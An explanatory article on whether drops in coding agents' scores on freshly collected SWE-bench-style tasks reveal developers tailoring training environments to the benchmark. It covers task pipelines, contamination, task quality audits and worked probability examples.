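# Score drops on freshly collected agent tasks as evidence of environment targeting

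## The benchmark, the fresh tasks and the suspicion

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps, running commands and reading and editing files until it submits a result. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, has 500 tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests in Python projects.

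Because the tasks come from public code, anyone can collect newer ones in much the same way, and agents often do worse on them. If an agent resolves 75% of the benchmark tasks and 60% of a fresh set, its score drops by 15 percentage points. Some researchers take such a drop as a sign that developers trained the model on the benchmark, or on tasks built to resemble it. Others attribute it to the new tasks being harder or faulty, or to differences in how the testers ran the two sets.

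### One task from start to finish

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a sound task. It began with an issue, a user's report of a fault, on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. The user had passed the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a SymPy function named `kernS`, which should have turned it into a formula. The function crashed instead because it used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The issue consists of a title, a few lines of code and the error message.

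The agent receives this text and a snapshot of the SymPy codebase from before the project's developers fixed the fault. It then works on its own. In a typical run, it might search the code for `kernS`, open the file, run the user's example to see the crash, change the function so that `kern` always has a value, run the example again, and submit a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add.

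The agent never sees the tests that grade its patch. When SymPy's developers fixed the bug, they added a test that checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. This test fails on the snapshot and passes after a correct repair, so it belongs to the FAIL_TO_PASS group. A second group, PASS_TO_PASS, holds tests that already pass on the snapshot and must still pass after the repair, so that an agent cannot fix one function by breaking another. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The developers' own change, known as the gold patch, shows that the tests can be passed, but the agent's patch does not have to resemble it. An agent's resolved rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

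A nearly correct patch gets no credit. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the original benchmark, describes a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator. Sphinx was ignoring a formatting option for one type of heading. The model rewrote the correct function, but as though the option were always on, so the patch failed a test that builds the documentation with the option off.

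### Where the 500 tasks came from

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 12 popular Python repositories. They selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The median task has 51 tests that check whether existing behaviour still works. The models of 2023 were given the issue and a selection of files and wrote a patch in one step, rather than working as agents. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

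OpenAI suspected that the set understated what models could do, because some tests checked for details that no reader of the issue could have guessed, such as the exact wording of a warning message. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. The screening cut 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. With the best harness then available, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

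SWE-bench Verified appealed to developers because its tasks were real work, people had checked them, and the tests gave a yes or no without a human judge. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators also released software that runs each task in its own container, which made scores easier to reproduce. OpenAI also used the score as one of its measures of how far a model could act on its own. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) said that Verified had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases" and explained why the company had stopped reporting the score. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. When the leaders are so close together, a gain of two or three points is worth having at a launch.

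The set is also narrow, so a developer who wanted to train a model for it would know fairly well what kinds of task to use. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports that 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from the plotting library Matplotlib and 32 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Those five account for 83% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, add that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier and that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. The screeners had judged that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten of the tasks within an hour.

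### Exam question and training exercise

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the successful approaches more likely. If 5 of 64 attempts at the SymPy task repair `kernS`, those 5 pass the tests, and the adjustment pushes the model towards what they did and away from what the other 59 did. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, common methods have no difference in scores to use, and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that supply them, report that buyers therefore want tasks a model can solve occasionally, perhaps once in 64 or 128 attempts.

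A task with a runnable setup and an automatic grader becomes a training environment when someone uses the graded outcomes to change a model's weights. A SWE-bench task needs no additions for this, because the issue serves as the instruction, the snapshot as the place to work, and the tests as the grader. Barber and Denain report that customers use the same products for training and benchmarking, though one startup employee estimated that requests for training were ten to twenty times as common as requests for benchmarking. Most of their interviewees' price estimates fell between $200 and $2,000 a task.

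Model developers do mine GitHub for such exercises. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on the model of that name, describes a pipeline that gathers issues and pull requests from repositories with more than ten stars, builds a runnable copy of each project, and runs its tests before and after the change. This closely resembles the way SWE-bench was built. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models whose training relied on feedback from running tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company's Beam model went through more than 100 million reinforcement learning attempts in four weeks, with software engineering as one of several subjects. The SWE-bench team also offers SWE-smith, a resource for training agents, on the benchmark's site.

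Models are sometimes trained on a benchmark's own tasks. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) split Verified in two, training a model on 230 tasks and keeping 270 for testing. The model's resolved rate rose from 33.9% to 45.7% on the training tasks and from 31.9% to 43.0% on the test tasks. The split was open and the purpose was research, so nobody was misled. But the gain on the test tasks was almost as large, and a developer could have achieved it without training on any of them. For this sort of reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends that evaluators separate training and test material by environment, not just by task.

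### Environment targeting and its neighbours

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, voiced this suspicion in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said that AI companies all have teams that produce new training environments, and he thinks the people deciding what goes into them "take inspiration from the evals", often without meaning to, because they want the scores to look good on release day. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less impressive career than a classmate who practises for 100 hours and does well.

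Environment targeting here means choosing or building training environments to resemble a benchmark, so that the benchmark score rises more than general ability does. It can happen without any benchmark task entering the training data. For example, a developer would be targeting if, with a launch in view, it filled the training mix with short bug fixes in Django-like Python projects and left out the other work that programmers do. A developer who trains on thousands of GitHub issues because customers want their bugs fixed, and whose model gets better at fixing bugs everywhere, is not targeting, even if the Verified score goes up.

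Several other things can raise a benchmark score, and people often run them together with targeting.

Task memorisation means the model has seen a particular benchmark task, or its solution, in training. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identifier of one Django task and a fragment of its description, the model wrote out the fix, including the exact condition Django's developers had added.

Repository familiarity is knowledge of a codebase that helps with any task in it, old or new. On another Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. This kind of knowledge can be hard to distinguish from memorisation. A model trained on Django's release notes has in effect been trained on hints to some of the tasks, though nobody set out to train it on the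 benchmark.

Format familiarity is skill at one kind of task and grading, which a model gains by training on many tasks built the same way. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SWE-bench's own extraction script to build tasks from 11 other repositories. Training an open model on 491 successful attempts at those tasks raised its resolved rate on Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Some of that gain may reflect broader skill, since the trained model also got stuck repeating a single action less often on Verified, which would help an agent with almost any job. Targeting by a developer will usually produce format familiarity in a model, but so will a lot of honest training.

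Tuning the harness to the benchmark improves the program around the model without changing the model. Brand and Denain cite Claude 3.7, whose score on Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. To keep such tuning from affecting its comparisons, the benchmark's team tests language models in one deliberately plain harness, mini-SWE-agent. According to the SWE-bench site, the team does not adjust this harness to raise scores.

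*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a coarser division. It uses "benchleaking" only when test items enter the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for optimising for a benchmark without training on its test items, for instance by generating similar examples or tuning the model to the answer format. Environment targeting is a form of benchmaxxing by this definition.

### New tasks and the inference

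Jimenez and colleagues saw from the start that their method could supply new tasks indefinitely, and they suggested testing models on issues written after the models were trained. They also made a rough comparison of older and newer tasks. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, and most of the other models also showed little difference. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, uses the same idea. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the benchmark's builders keep gathering new problems and sort them by publication date, so that a tester can pick those published after a model's training.

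A fresh task is one created after a given model's training cutoff or after its release. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains nothing new, and the release usually comes later. An issue that arose between the two dates is fresh only if the developer's stated cutoff is accurate and covers every stage of training, including reinforcement learning. An issue that arose after the release is safer, because the developer had already finished training the version under test. Freshness also depends on which model is being tested. A bug that a project fixed in March is fresh for a model released in February but may be in the training data of that model's successor.

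The inference examined here is that if an agent does markedly worse on new tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's, part of its benchmark score depended on the benchmark itself. This assumes that a score reflecting general skill would carry over to the new tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* relies on the same assumption, treating a result as honest if it holds up on fresh or slightly altered versions of the tasks.

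Whether a score drop on fresh tasks suggests environment targeting depends largely on whether those tasks are of the same kind as the benchmark's. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that models consistently did worse on their new tasks than on SWE-bench. They considered overfitting of models and harnesses to SWE-bench as one possible reason. But their collection also included some demanding repositories, such as the data-analysis library pandas, and its average gold patch changed about 70 lines of code, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

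## What each explanation predicts

Pan and colleagues could not distinguish between two possible explanations for the low scores on their new tasks from the scores alone. Other comparisons can help, because the explanations predict different results when, for example, the new issues come from familiar projects or the model is older than the benchmark. Testers should write these predictions down before they run anything, since almost any pattern of scores is easy to explain afterwards.

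### Five explanations, five comparisons

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. "Drop" means a lower score than on the original benchmark. The old repositories are the 12 in SWE-bench. The column on later and earlier fresh tasks compares two groups of tasks, both newer than the model's training cutoff.

| Explanation | New issues in old repositories | New repositories | Reworded old tasks | Later against earlier fresh tasks | Models that predate the benchmark |
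|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | Drop | Drop of similar size | Drop, if the wording triggered the recall | No further fall | Small drop or none |
| Repository familiarity | Little or no drop | Drop | No drop | Slow fall in old repositories as their code changes | Drop in new repositories |
| Format familiarity | No drop | No drop | No drop | No further fall | No drop |
| Harder or faulty new tasks | Drop if the new issues are harder | Drop if the new issues are harder | No drop | Up or down with each batch | Drop |
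| Software that changed after the training cutoff | Drop | Drop where the project or its libraries changed | No drop | Steady fall | Drop, often a larger one |

A tester can tell memorisation from repository familiarity by comparing scores on new issues from the old repositories with scores on equally hard new issues from other repositories. Memorisation predicts similar scores on both groups, because remembering old repairs helps with neither, while repository familiarity predicts higher scores on issues from the old repositories.

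Rewording an old task changes only its description and keeps the same bug, code and tests. If the new description gives the same information, a drop in the score suggests memorisation. However, the model may still recognise the task if the new description keeps the function names.

Batches of tasks differ in difficulty and in how many of their tasks are faulty. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to flag tasks with problems such as tests that require a name missing from the issue, or descriptions that rely on an outside web page. Given three attempts at each task, the model GLM-4.7 solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks and 6% of a sample of flagged ones. If one batch contained 10% flagged tasks and the next contained 40%, GLM-4.7's solve rate would fall from about 31% to 23% with no change in the model.

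Changes in software would lower scores more gradually. If a popular library renames a function in June, a model whose training data ends in March will tend to write the old name. The agent can recover by reading the error message or the installed code, but that uses up steps. More such changes accumulate each month, so this explanation predicts that scores will keep falling as tasks get further from the cutoff, whereas memorisation predicts a single fall at the cutoff and level scores after it.

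Models that predate SWE-bench, which appeared in late 2023, are an imperfect control for targeting, since their developers could not have targeted it. If such a model's score drops as much as its successors' scores do, targeting cannot explain its drop and is probably not needed to explain theirs. However, the repairs were on GitHub long before the benchmark existed, so an old model may still have memorised some of them. Most of these models also did poorly on the original tasks, so their scores had little room to fall. Claude 2's score could not have fallen by more than two points.

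### Why fresh tasks can miss environment targeting

The row for format familiarity predicts no drop in any column. A model that has practised on thousands of GitHub issues with hidden tests brings that practice to every new GitHub issue with hidden tests. If the tester collects fresh tasks by the benchmark's own recipe, the benefit raises both scores and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. As a rough sum:

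*drop = difference in difficulty + task memorisation + repository familiarity that does not carry over + format familiarity that does not carry over*

Suppose a model resolves 75% of the benchmark's tasks. Real scores do not divide neatly, but assume that 55 of those points come from general programming skill, 15 from practice on short Python fixes graded by tests, and 5 from remembered tasks and familiar repositories. On equally hard fresh tasks, built the same way from new repositories, the model resolves 70%. The 5-point drop reflects only the loss of remembered tasks and familiar repositories, because the 15 points from practising the format are still in the fresh score.

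A score drop on fresh tasks is not enough to establish that a developer targeted the benchmark, nor is the lack of one enough to rule it out. Environment targeting mostly produces familiarity with the task format, which should carry over to fresh tasks. It should cause a clear drop only if the developer went further, for instance by building environments from the benchmark's own repositories or closely copying its tasks. A developer that targeted the benchmark with a wide range of repositories could easily show no drop, while one that never considered the benchmark could show a drop because the new tasks were harder.

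To detect format familiarity, a tester needs tasks of a different form, such as building a large feature or working from a long conversation with a user. Difficulty then becomes a confounder again, because a low score may only mean that the tasks are hard.

### Training sets built like the exam

A public training set can closely resemble a benchmark without containing any of its tasks. Pan and colleagues used SWE-bench's own scripts to build SWE-Gym from other repositories. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks, slightly more than the original SWE-bench, and setting up its environments took about 200 hours of human work.

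The average SWE-Gym issue has 240 words, compared with 195 in SWE-bench, and comes with 10 tests that the repair must turn from failing to passing, compared with 9. Codebases average 341,000 lines in SWE-Gym and 364,000 in SWE-bench. The gold patches differ more, editing an average of 2.5 files in SWE-Gym and 1.7 in SWE-bench. SWE-Gym also has a smaller, easier version, made with the filters that produced SWE-bench's easier subset, SWE-bench Lite. The average patch edits 10.6 lines in that version and 10.1 in SWE-bench Lite.

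In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline, run by the cloud company Nebius, that automates SWE-bench's way of collecting tasks. The pipeline produces both training tasks and fresh test tasks. The team published 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python repositories for training, and their benchmark of recent tasks had 294 tasks from 169 repositories at the time of the paper. To label task quality, they trained a model on the judgements of the developers who had screened SWE-bench Verified.

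*SWE-rebench V2* extends the method to 32,079 training tasks in 20 programming languages. It prompts three language models with the rubric that the Verified screeners used, and keeps an issue only if all three rate it clear enough. This is sensible quality control, because a model can learn the wrong thing from a faulty task, but it also means that the training tasks were filtered by a version of the criteria used to select the benchmark's tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model by reinforcement learning on the new collection, so the paper has no before-and-after scores on either Verified or fresh tasks.

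If a model is trained on one of these collections and then tested on SWE-rebench's latest issues, the same people made its training tasks and its test tasks. The test can still detect memorisation, because the issues are new, but it is poorly suited to detecting practice with the task format.

Some imitation is more direct. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) generated training tasks by asking a language model to change a codebase and then describe the change. For the description, they gave the model an example from Verified and told it to follow the format. They report that the training data contained no information about the benchmark's bugs. They aimed to find a cheap way to train agents for private codebases, but a developer could use the same method to target Verified.

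### Models whose added training is known

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. In academic experiments, researchers train a published model on a known set of tasks and measure its scores before and after, though the model's original training data is usually still unknown.

The training experiment in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, which used 230 of the Verified tasks for training, comes close to testing the blind spot directly. Of the 270 test tasks, 180 came from repositories that also supplied training tasks and 90 came from repositories that did not. The resolved rate rose by 11.1 points in both groups.

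Suppose an outsider suspects that the developer trained on those 230 tasks and compares them with the 90 from untouched repositories. The gap between the two groups was 5.0 points before training (33.9% against 28.9%) and 5.7 points afterwards (45.7% against 40.0%). Although the model had trained on part of the benchmark, both groups improved by more than 11 points and the gap widened by only 0.7 points, which is less than one task in the group of 90.

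All 500 tasks come from Verified, and the researchers had studied all of them while developing their method, so the tasks were not fresh. The training also rewarded habits that should help anywhere, such as writing tests that catch wrong repairs. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, rose from 2.3% to 20.2%. Some of what looks like format familiarity here may therefore be skill.

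The effect of repository familiarity was clearer when researchers deliberately trained models on one repository. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built 50,000 tasks by planting bugs in 128 repositories, excluding the 12 used in SWE-bench. In a side experiment, they specialised models in SymPy, one of those 12. They planted 1,276 bugs in a copy of its code from just before January 2022 and collected 700 successful attempts at repairing them. They tested the models on the 22 SymPy tasks in SWE-bench Verified that date from after the copy. A small model trained on the SymPy attempts resolved 21.2%, against 13.6% for the same model trained on 700 attempts from 100 repositories. A larger model, already trained on the general set, rose from 33.3% to 42.4% after training on the SymPy attempts.

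The design is worth copying because the models practised on code that was older than the test issues. But a nine-point gain on 22 tasks means just two more tasks solved. The 2022 issues were also old enough that they could have been in the original model's training data, and Yang and colleagues report no score for the specialised models on fresh tasks, so it is impossible to compute a drop.

Shen and colleagues had about ten times as many test tasks, because they specialised a model in Django. Trained on 8,000 recorded attempts at synthetic tasks, the model resolved 52.2% of the Django tasks in Verified, slightly more than the much larger model that had produced the attempts. A version trained on general code did not reach that level even with 16,000 attempts. But their copies of Django came from five dates spread over the period of the benchmark's tasks, and a later copy normally contains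 the fixes for earlier bugs. Some of the gain may come from having seen the fixed code. They evaluated only on Verified, so again there is no drop to compute.

That gap is common. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, trained small models on 1,600 SWE-smith tasks and also tested them only on Verified. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a much larger rise on Verified, from 22.0% to 64.0%, after training on SWE-bench-style tasks. That rise alone does not show how much of the gain would carry over to new issues.

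### An agent tested on both sets

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on Verified and on fresh tasks at each stage of training, which the other studies do not. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, and selected 7,249 SWE-rebench tasks, excluding those with unreliable tests, unclear descriptions or very large repairs. They first fine-tuned the model on 6,548 of its own successful attempts, then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning with ten attempts at each task.

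They kept the SWE-rebench tasks from May and June 2025 out of training and used them as fresh tests. The table gives resolved rates in percent, averaged over ten runs, with the drops in percentage points. A negative drop means the model did better on the fresh tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is another company's model, which the researchers ran in the same setup.

| Model or stage | Verified | May | June | Drop, May | Drop, June |
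|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4 | 14.5 | 14.6 | −3.1 | −3.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| After first round of reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 36.5 | 31.2 | −0.8 | 4.5 |
| After second round | 39.0 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 31.5 | 2.8 | 8.1 |

Training raised the score by 27.6 points on Verified, 20.5 on the May tasks and 17.1 on the June tasks. Most of the gain carried over to the fresh tasks, but the drop from Verified grew by 7.1 points for May and 10.5 for June. The developers had not trained the agent on Verified, though someone who saw only the finished agent might take its drop as a sign that they had. Their training tasks came from the same pipeline as the fresh ones, so any advantage from knowing the format should have favoured the fresh tasks.

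The most likely reason for the drops is a different mix of difficulty. The untrained model did better on the fresh tasks, which suggests that they included more very easy ones. They may also have included more nearly impossible ones, which matter only once a model has solved the easy ones. DeepSeek has a different history but a similar Verified score, and its scores dropped by similar amounts, which supports this explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because DeepSeek's training data is unknown.

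Alternatively, the original model may already have had some knowledge of Django and SymPy that it could not use. Golubev and colleagues say its main problem was failing to follow instructions, which led to badly formatted commands. Training that fixed this would have let the model use any such knowledge, increasing the drop without any new exposure to the benchmark. The team also used 50 Verified tasks to check progress during training, which may have biased their choices slightly towards that benchmark.

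The fresh sets are small. The published percentages are consistent with about 40 tasks a month, so each task is worth about 2.5 points, and the batches differ a good deal. On tasks from March and April, Badertdinov and colleagues found a drop of 18.4 points for the same DeepSeek model, though possibly with a somewhat different harness. If changing software explained the drops, the later batch should show the larger drop, but it shows the smaller one.

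### Practice that helps with unfamiliar work

Experiments so far have not settled whether practice at the format improves performance on tasks in other formats. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), of the data company Surge AI, trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. 1,000 followed the format of SWE-bench, and 700 were command-line tasks. The researchers checked that no training task overlapped with the six test benchmarks.

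The model improved on all six benchmarks, including four that appeared after the training data was complete. On DeepSWE, one of those four, the score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Its tasks, drawn from 91 repositories, require new features that average several hundred lines of code. On SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building whole systems, the model solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. The smallest gain, from 60.1% to 64.8%, was on SWE-bench Pro, whose format is closest to the training tasks.

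Mehta and colleagues compared runs before and after training and found that, on tasks the model solved only after training, it had become less likely to forget a requirement or break existing features. These habits are useful in any programming job, so the result is evidence that not every point gained from SWE-bench-style practice is inflation. It also confirms that such practice raises scores on tasks that did not exist during training, so a good score on fresh tasks cannot show that a developer avoided that practice. The study did not test on Verified, and each result for the trained model comes from a single run.

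### How far a drop should move the odds

As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 models come from developers that targeted the benchmark. The fresh tasks are somewhat harder than the old ones, so most models drop by 10 points or more, whether their developers targeted the benchmark (24 of 30, or 80%) or not (49 of 70, or 70%).

If a tester picks a model and finds such a drop, the probability that the model is targeted rises from 30% to 33%, because 24 of the 73 models that drop are targeted. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the drop rates for targeted and untargeted models, which is 80/70, or about 1.14, so the increase is small. If the model does not drop, the probability falls to 22% (6/27).

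If the tester finds fresh tasks that match the old ones in difficulty and quality, few untargeted models still drop, say 7 of the 70. But only 9 of the 30 targeted models drop, because most of them gained familiarity with the format, which carries over to the new tasks. A drop is now much more informative than it was with unmatched tasks, raising the probability of targeting from 30% to 9/16, or 56%. The absence of a drop lowers it only slightly, to 21/84, or 25%.

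## Collecting fresh tasks that can be compared with the old ones

In the invented example, a drop was much stronger evidence of environment targeting when the fresh tasks matched the old ones. Most real fresh tasks come from automatic pipelines, because building them by hand is slow. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68 experts took about a year to produce the 1,632 tasks of the multilingual benchmark Multi-SWE-bench. The paper's own pipeline, SWE-bench-Live, and Nebius's SWE-rebench both follow the recipe of the original SWE-bench. But each pipeline also has its own design choices at every step, and these can raise or lower an agent's score.

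### Finding issues that have fixes

SWE-rebench starts from a public archive of GitHub activity. Badertdinov and colleagues took about 450,000 pull requests with links to issues opened before May 2025. The pull requests came from more than 30,000 permissively licensed repositories with mostly Python code. The team kept a pull request if it had been merged, resolved a single issue, changed both tests and other code, and touched no more than 15 files. About 153,400 candidates remained.

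To build SWE-bench-Live, Zhang, He and colleagues first selected repositories. They started with the 8,577 Python repositories that had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub in April 2025, and kept the 3,316 that had more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks (copies made by other users) and at least 60% Python code. A licence check left 2,609. They then ran SWE-bench's collection script on these repositories' issues from January 2024 onwards. Their first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and a later version of *SWE-bench Goes Live!* reports 1,890 tasks from 223.

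Both sets cover far more projects than the 12 in Verified, and the added projects tend to be smaller. In SWE-bench-Live, codebases average 223,000 lines for tasks from the original SWE-bench repositories and 68,000 for the other tasks. An agent can search a small codebase more easily, but its model was probably trained on less text about it, so smaller codebases could raise or lower the score.

### Building the environment

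Next, the pipeline has to install each project so that its tests run. SWE-rebench groups the candidates by project version and gives a language model files such as the README. The model writes up to three installation recipes and revises them in response to error messages. This produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

The surviving tasks therefore come from projects that a language model could install. Badertdinov and colleagues tried the method on 18 tasks from the original SWE-bench that people had already set up by hand. It succeeded on 8 with three recipes per task and on 9 with ten. Some tasks failed because the pipeline could not read the output of customised test systems, such as Django's. Django supplies nearly half of Verified, so an automatic pipeline may lose many tasks of the kind most common in the old benchmark.

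SWE-bench-Live uses an agent for this step, which picks a starting container, runs installation commands and reads the errors. A second agent runs the project's tests and reports any failures to the first. Old code often breaks when the installer fetches the newest version of every library, so Zhang, He and colleagues restrict it to versions published before the date of the code. SWE-rebench instead records the versions that worked the first time and reuses them.

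### Running the tests before and after the gold patch

Like SWE-bench, both pipelines keep a task only if the gold patch makes at least one failing test pass. SWE-rebench also requires that every test in the pull request that failed before the patch passes after it, and that no test that passed before now fails. After this step, 21,336 tasks remained, about one in seven of the candidates and fewer than one in twenty of the original pull requests.

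The pipelines differ in how many tests they run. SWE-rebench runs the tests that came with the pull request, while SWE-bench-Live runs the project's whole test suite. The median SWE-bench-Live task has 1,865 tests that already pass and must keep passing, compared with 51 in the original SWE-bench. The extra tests make the task stricter, because a patch that breaks a distant part of the code is more likely to fail.

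It also leaves more room for flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. SWE-bench-Live repeats its test runs and discards tasks with inconsistent results. For SWE-rebench V2, which started from 580,000 candidates, Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times. But a test that fails at random one time in twenty has about an 86% chance of passing all three runs, and if it stays in the task, it will reject one correct patch in twenty.

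### Judging whether a task is fair

A task can pass all these checks and still be unfair, because the gold patch passes tests its own developers wrote for it. People screened Verified for this problem, while SWE-rebench relies on its model of the screeners' judgements. Badertdinov and colleagues tested that model on 413 judgements they had kept out of training.

| What the model labels | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Share of hard, unclear or faulty cases it catches |
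|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (over an hour's work) | 81% | 76% | 71% |
| Issue clarity | 79% | 80% | 20% |
| Test correctness | 67% | 56% | 42% |

The model's 79% accuracy on issue clarity is no better than calling every issue clear, and it catches only one unclear issue in five. It does better at judging tests, but 34% of the cases it passed as sound still had faulty tests, compared with 44% of all 413 cases.

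The only task label used in the published criteria for SWE-rebench's 294-task benchmark is complexity. The team selected issues from 2025 with descriptions of 16 to 1,000 words, gold patches of at most 500 words in at most three files, and low or moderate complexity. They also removed tasks whose tests, before the fix, stopped because a name did not exist. This excludes tasks where the agent would have to guess a new function's name, but it may also exclude fair tasks where the issue gives the name.

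| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench benchmark (2025) | SWE-bench-Live, first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 294 | 1,319 |
| Repositories | 12 | 169 | 93 |
| Age of issues | Half from 2020 or earlier | 2025 | January 2024 to April 2025 |
| Cap on gold patch | None | 3 files, 500 words | None |
| Check for fairness | Three developers per task | Automatic filters | Repeated test runs |

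Badertdinov and colleagues concede that some of their tasks may be poorly described or impossible to solve from the issue alone, and that this can lower scores relative to hand-screened benchmarks. The effect could be large, since GPT-4o's resolved rate on the original SWE-bench roughly doubled once developers had screened the tasks, all of which had already passed the automatic test check. Some of the increase may have occurred because the screened tasks were easier as well as fairer.

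Strict screening can also make a set too easy. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) cites an earlier observation that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favours small code changes. Its November 2026 benchmark covers 13 less common programming languages, for which good tasks are scarce, so it repairs faulty tasks instead of discarding them. One model attempts the task, a second judges from the attempt whether the first model or the task was at fault, and a third rewrites the tests or adds a clarification. A later audit using 5,688 stored attempts still removed 35 of the 237 tasks that had passed this process.

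### Which date counts

A task can be fresh by the date its fix became public but not by the date its issue appeared. Suppose a project receives a bug report on 10 March and merges the fix on 20 April, and a model's training data ends on 31 March. The training data may include the report and any repair that users suggested in the comments, but it cannot include the merged change.

The issue date is usually the safer choice because the fix normally comes later, but a developer may write the fix in a public branch and open the issue afterwards to document it. The most cautious rule is to use the earlier of the issue and pull request dates. A tester can do this with SWE-rebench because its pipeline records both.

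The tester must then compare that date with the model's training cutoff or its release. Badertdinov and colleagues use the release date, and their leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes older issues. That rule is cautious, but the tester has to wait for new issues. SWE-bench-Live's first release averaged about 80 tasks a month, and the SWE-rebench batches that Golubev and colleagues used had about 40. At those rates, collecting 200 tasks after a release takes two and a half to five months, and by then the developer may have released a successor.

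A benchmark described as "fresh" may only be newer than SWE-bench. Zhang, He and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated 19 February 2025 on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. If the issues are spread evenly over that period, about seven in eight are older than the model. The release-date rule would exclude these older issues, even though some may postdate the model's training cutoff. It would also exclude nearly all of the tasks for GPT-4.1, which was tested in a version dated 14 April 2025.

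Freshly collected tasks may already be in a public training set by the time a later model is released. SWE-rebench's 294 benchmark tasks belong to the same collection that Nebius published for training agents, so a developer who trains on the whole collection also trains on the test. The resulting model may show little or no drop because it was trained on both the old and the fresh tasks. To compare it with an older model, the tester has to run both models on issues newer than either of them.

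### An audit and a repair

SWE-Bench Pro shows how many faults can survive in a benchmark that people helped to write. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presented the benchmark as a much harder successor to SWE-bench. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. People wrote the specification for each task, which should have made the tasks clearer than raw GitHub issues. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

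In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, for reasons given in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults among the other 445.

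The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, the models passed at least a third of the broken ones, or 10% of all tasks. Some faults, such as weak tests, make a task easier. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing the missing detail or remembering the real fix.

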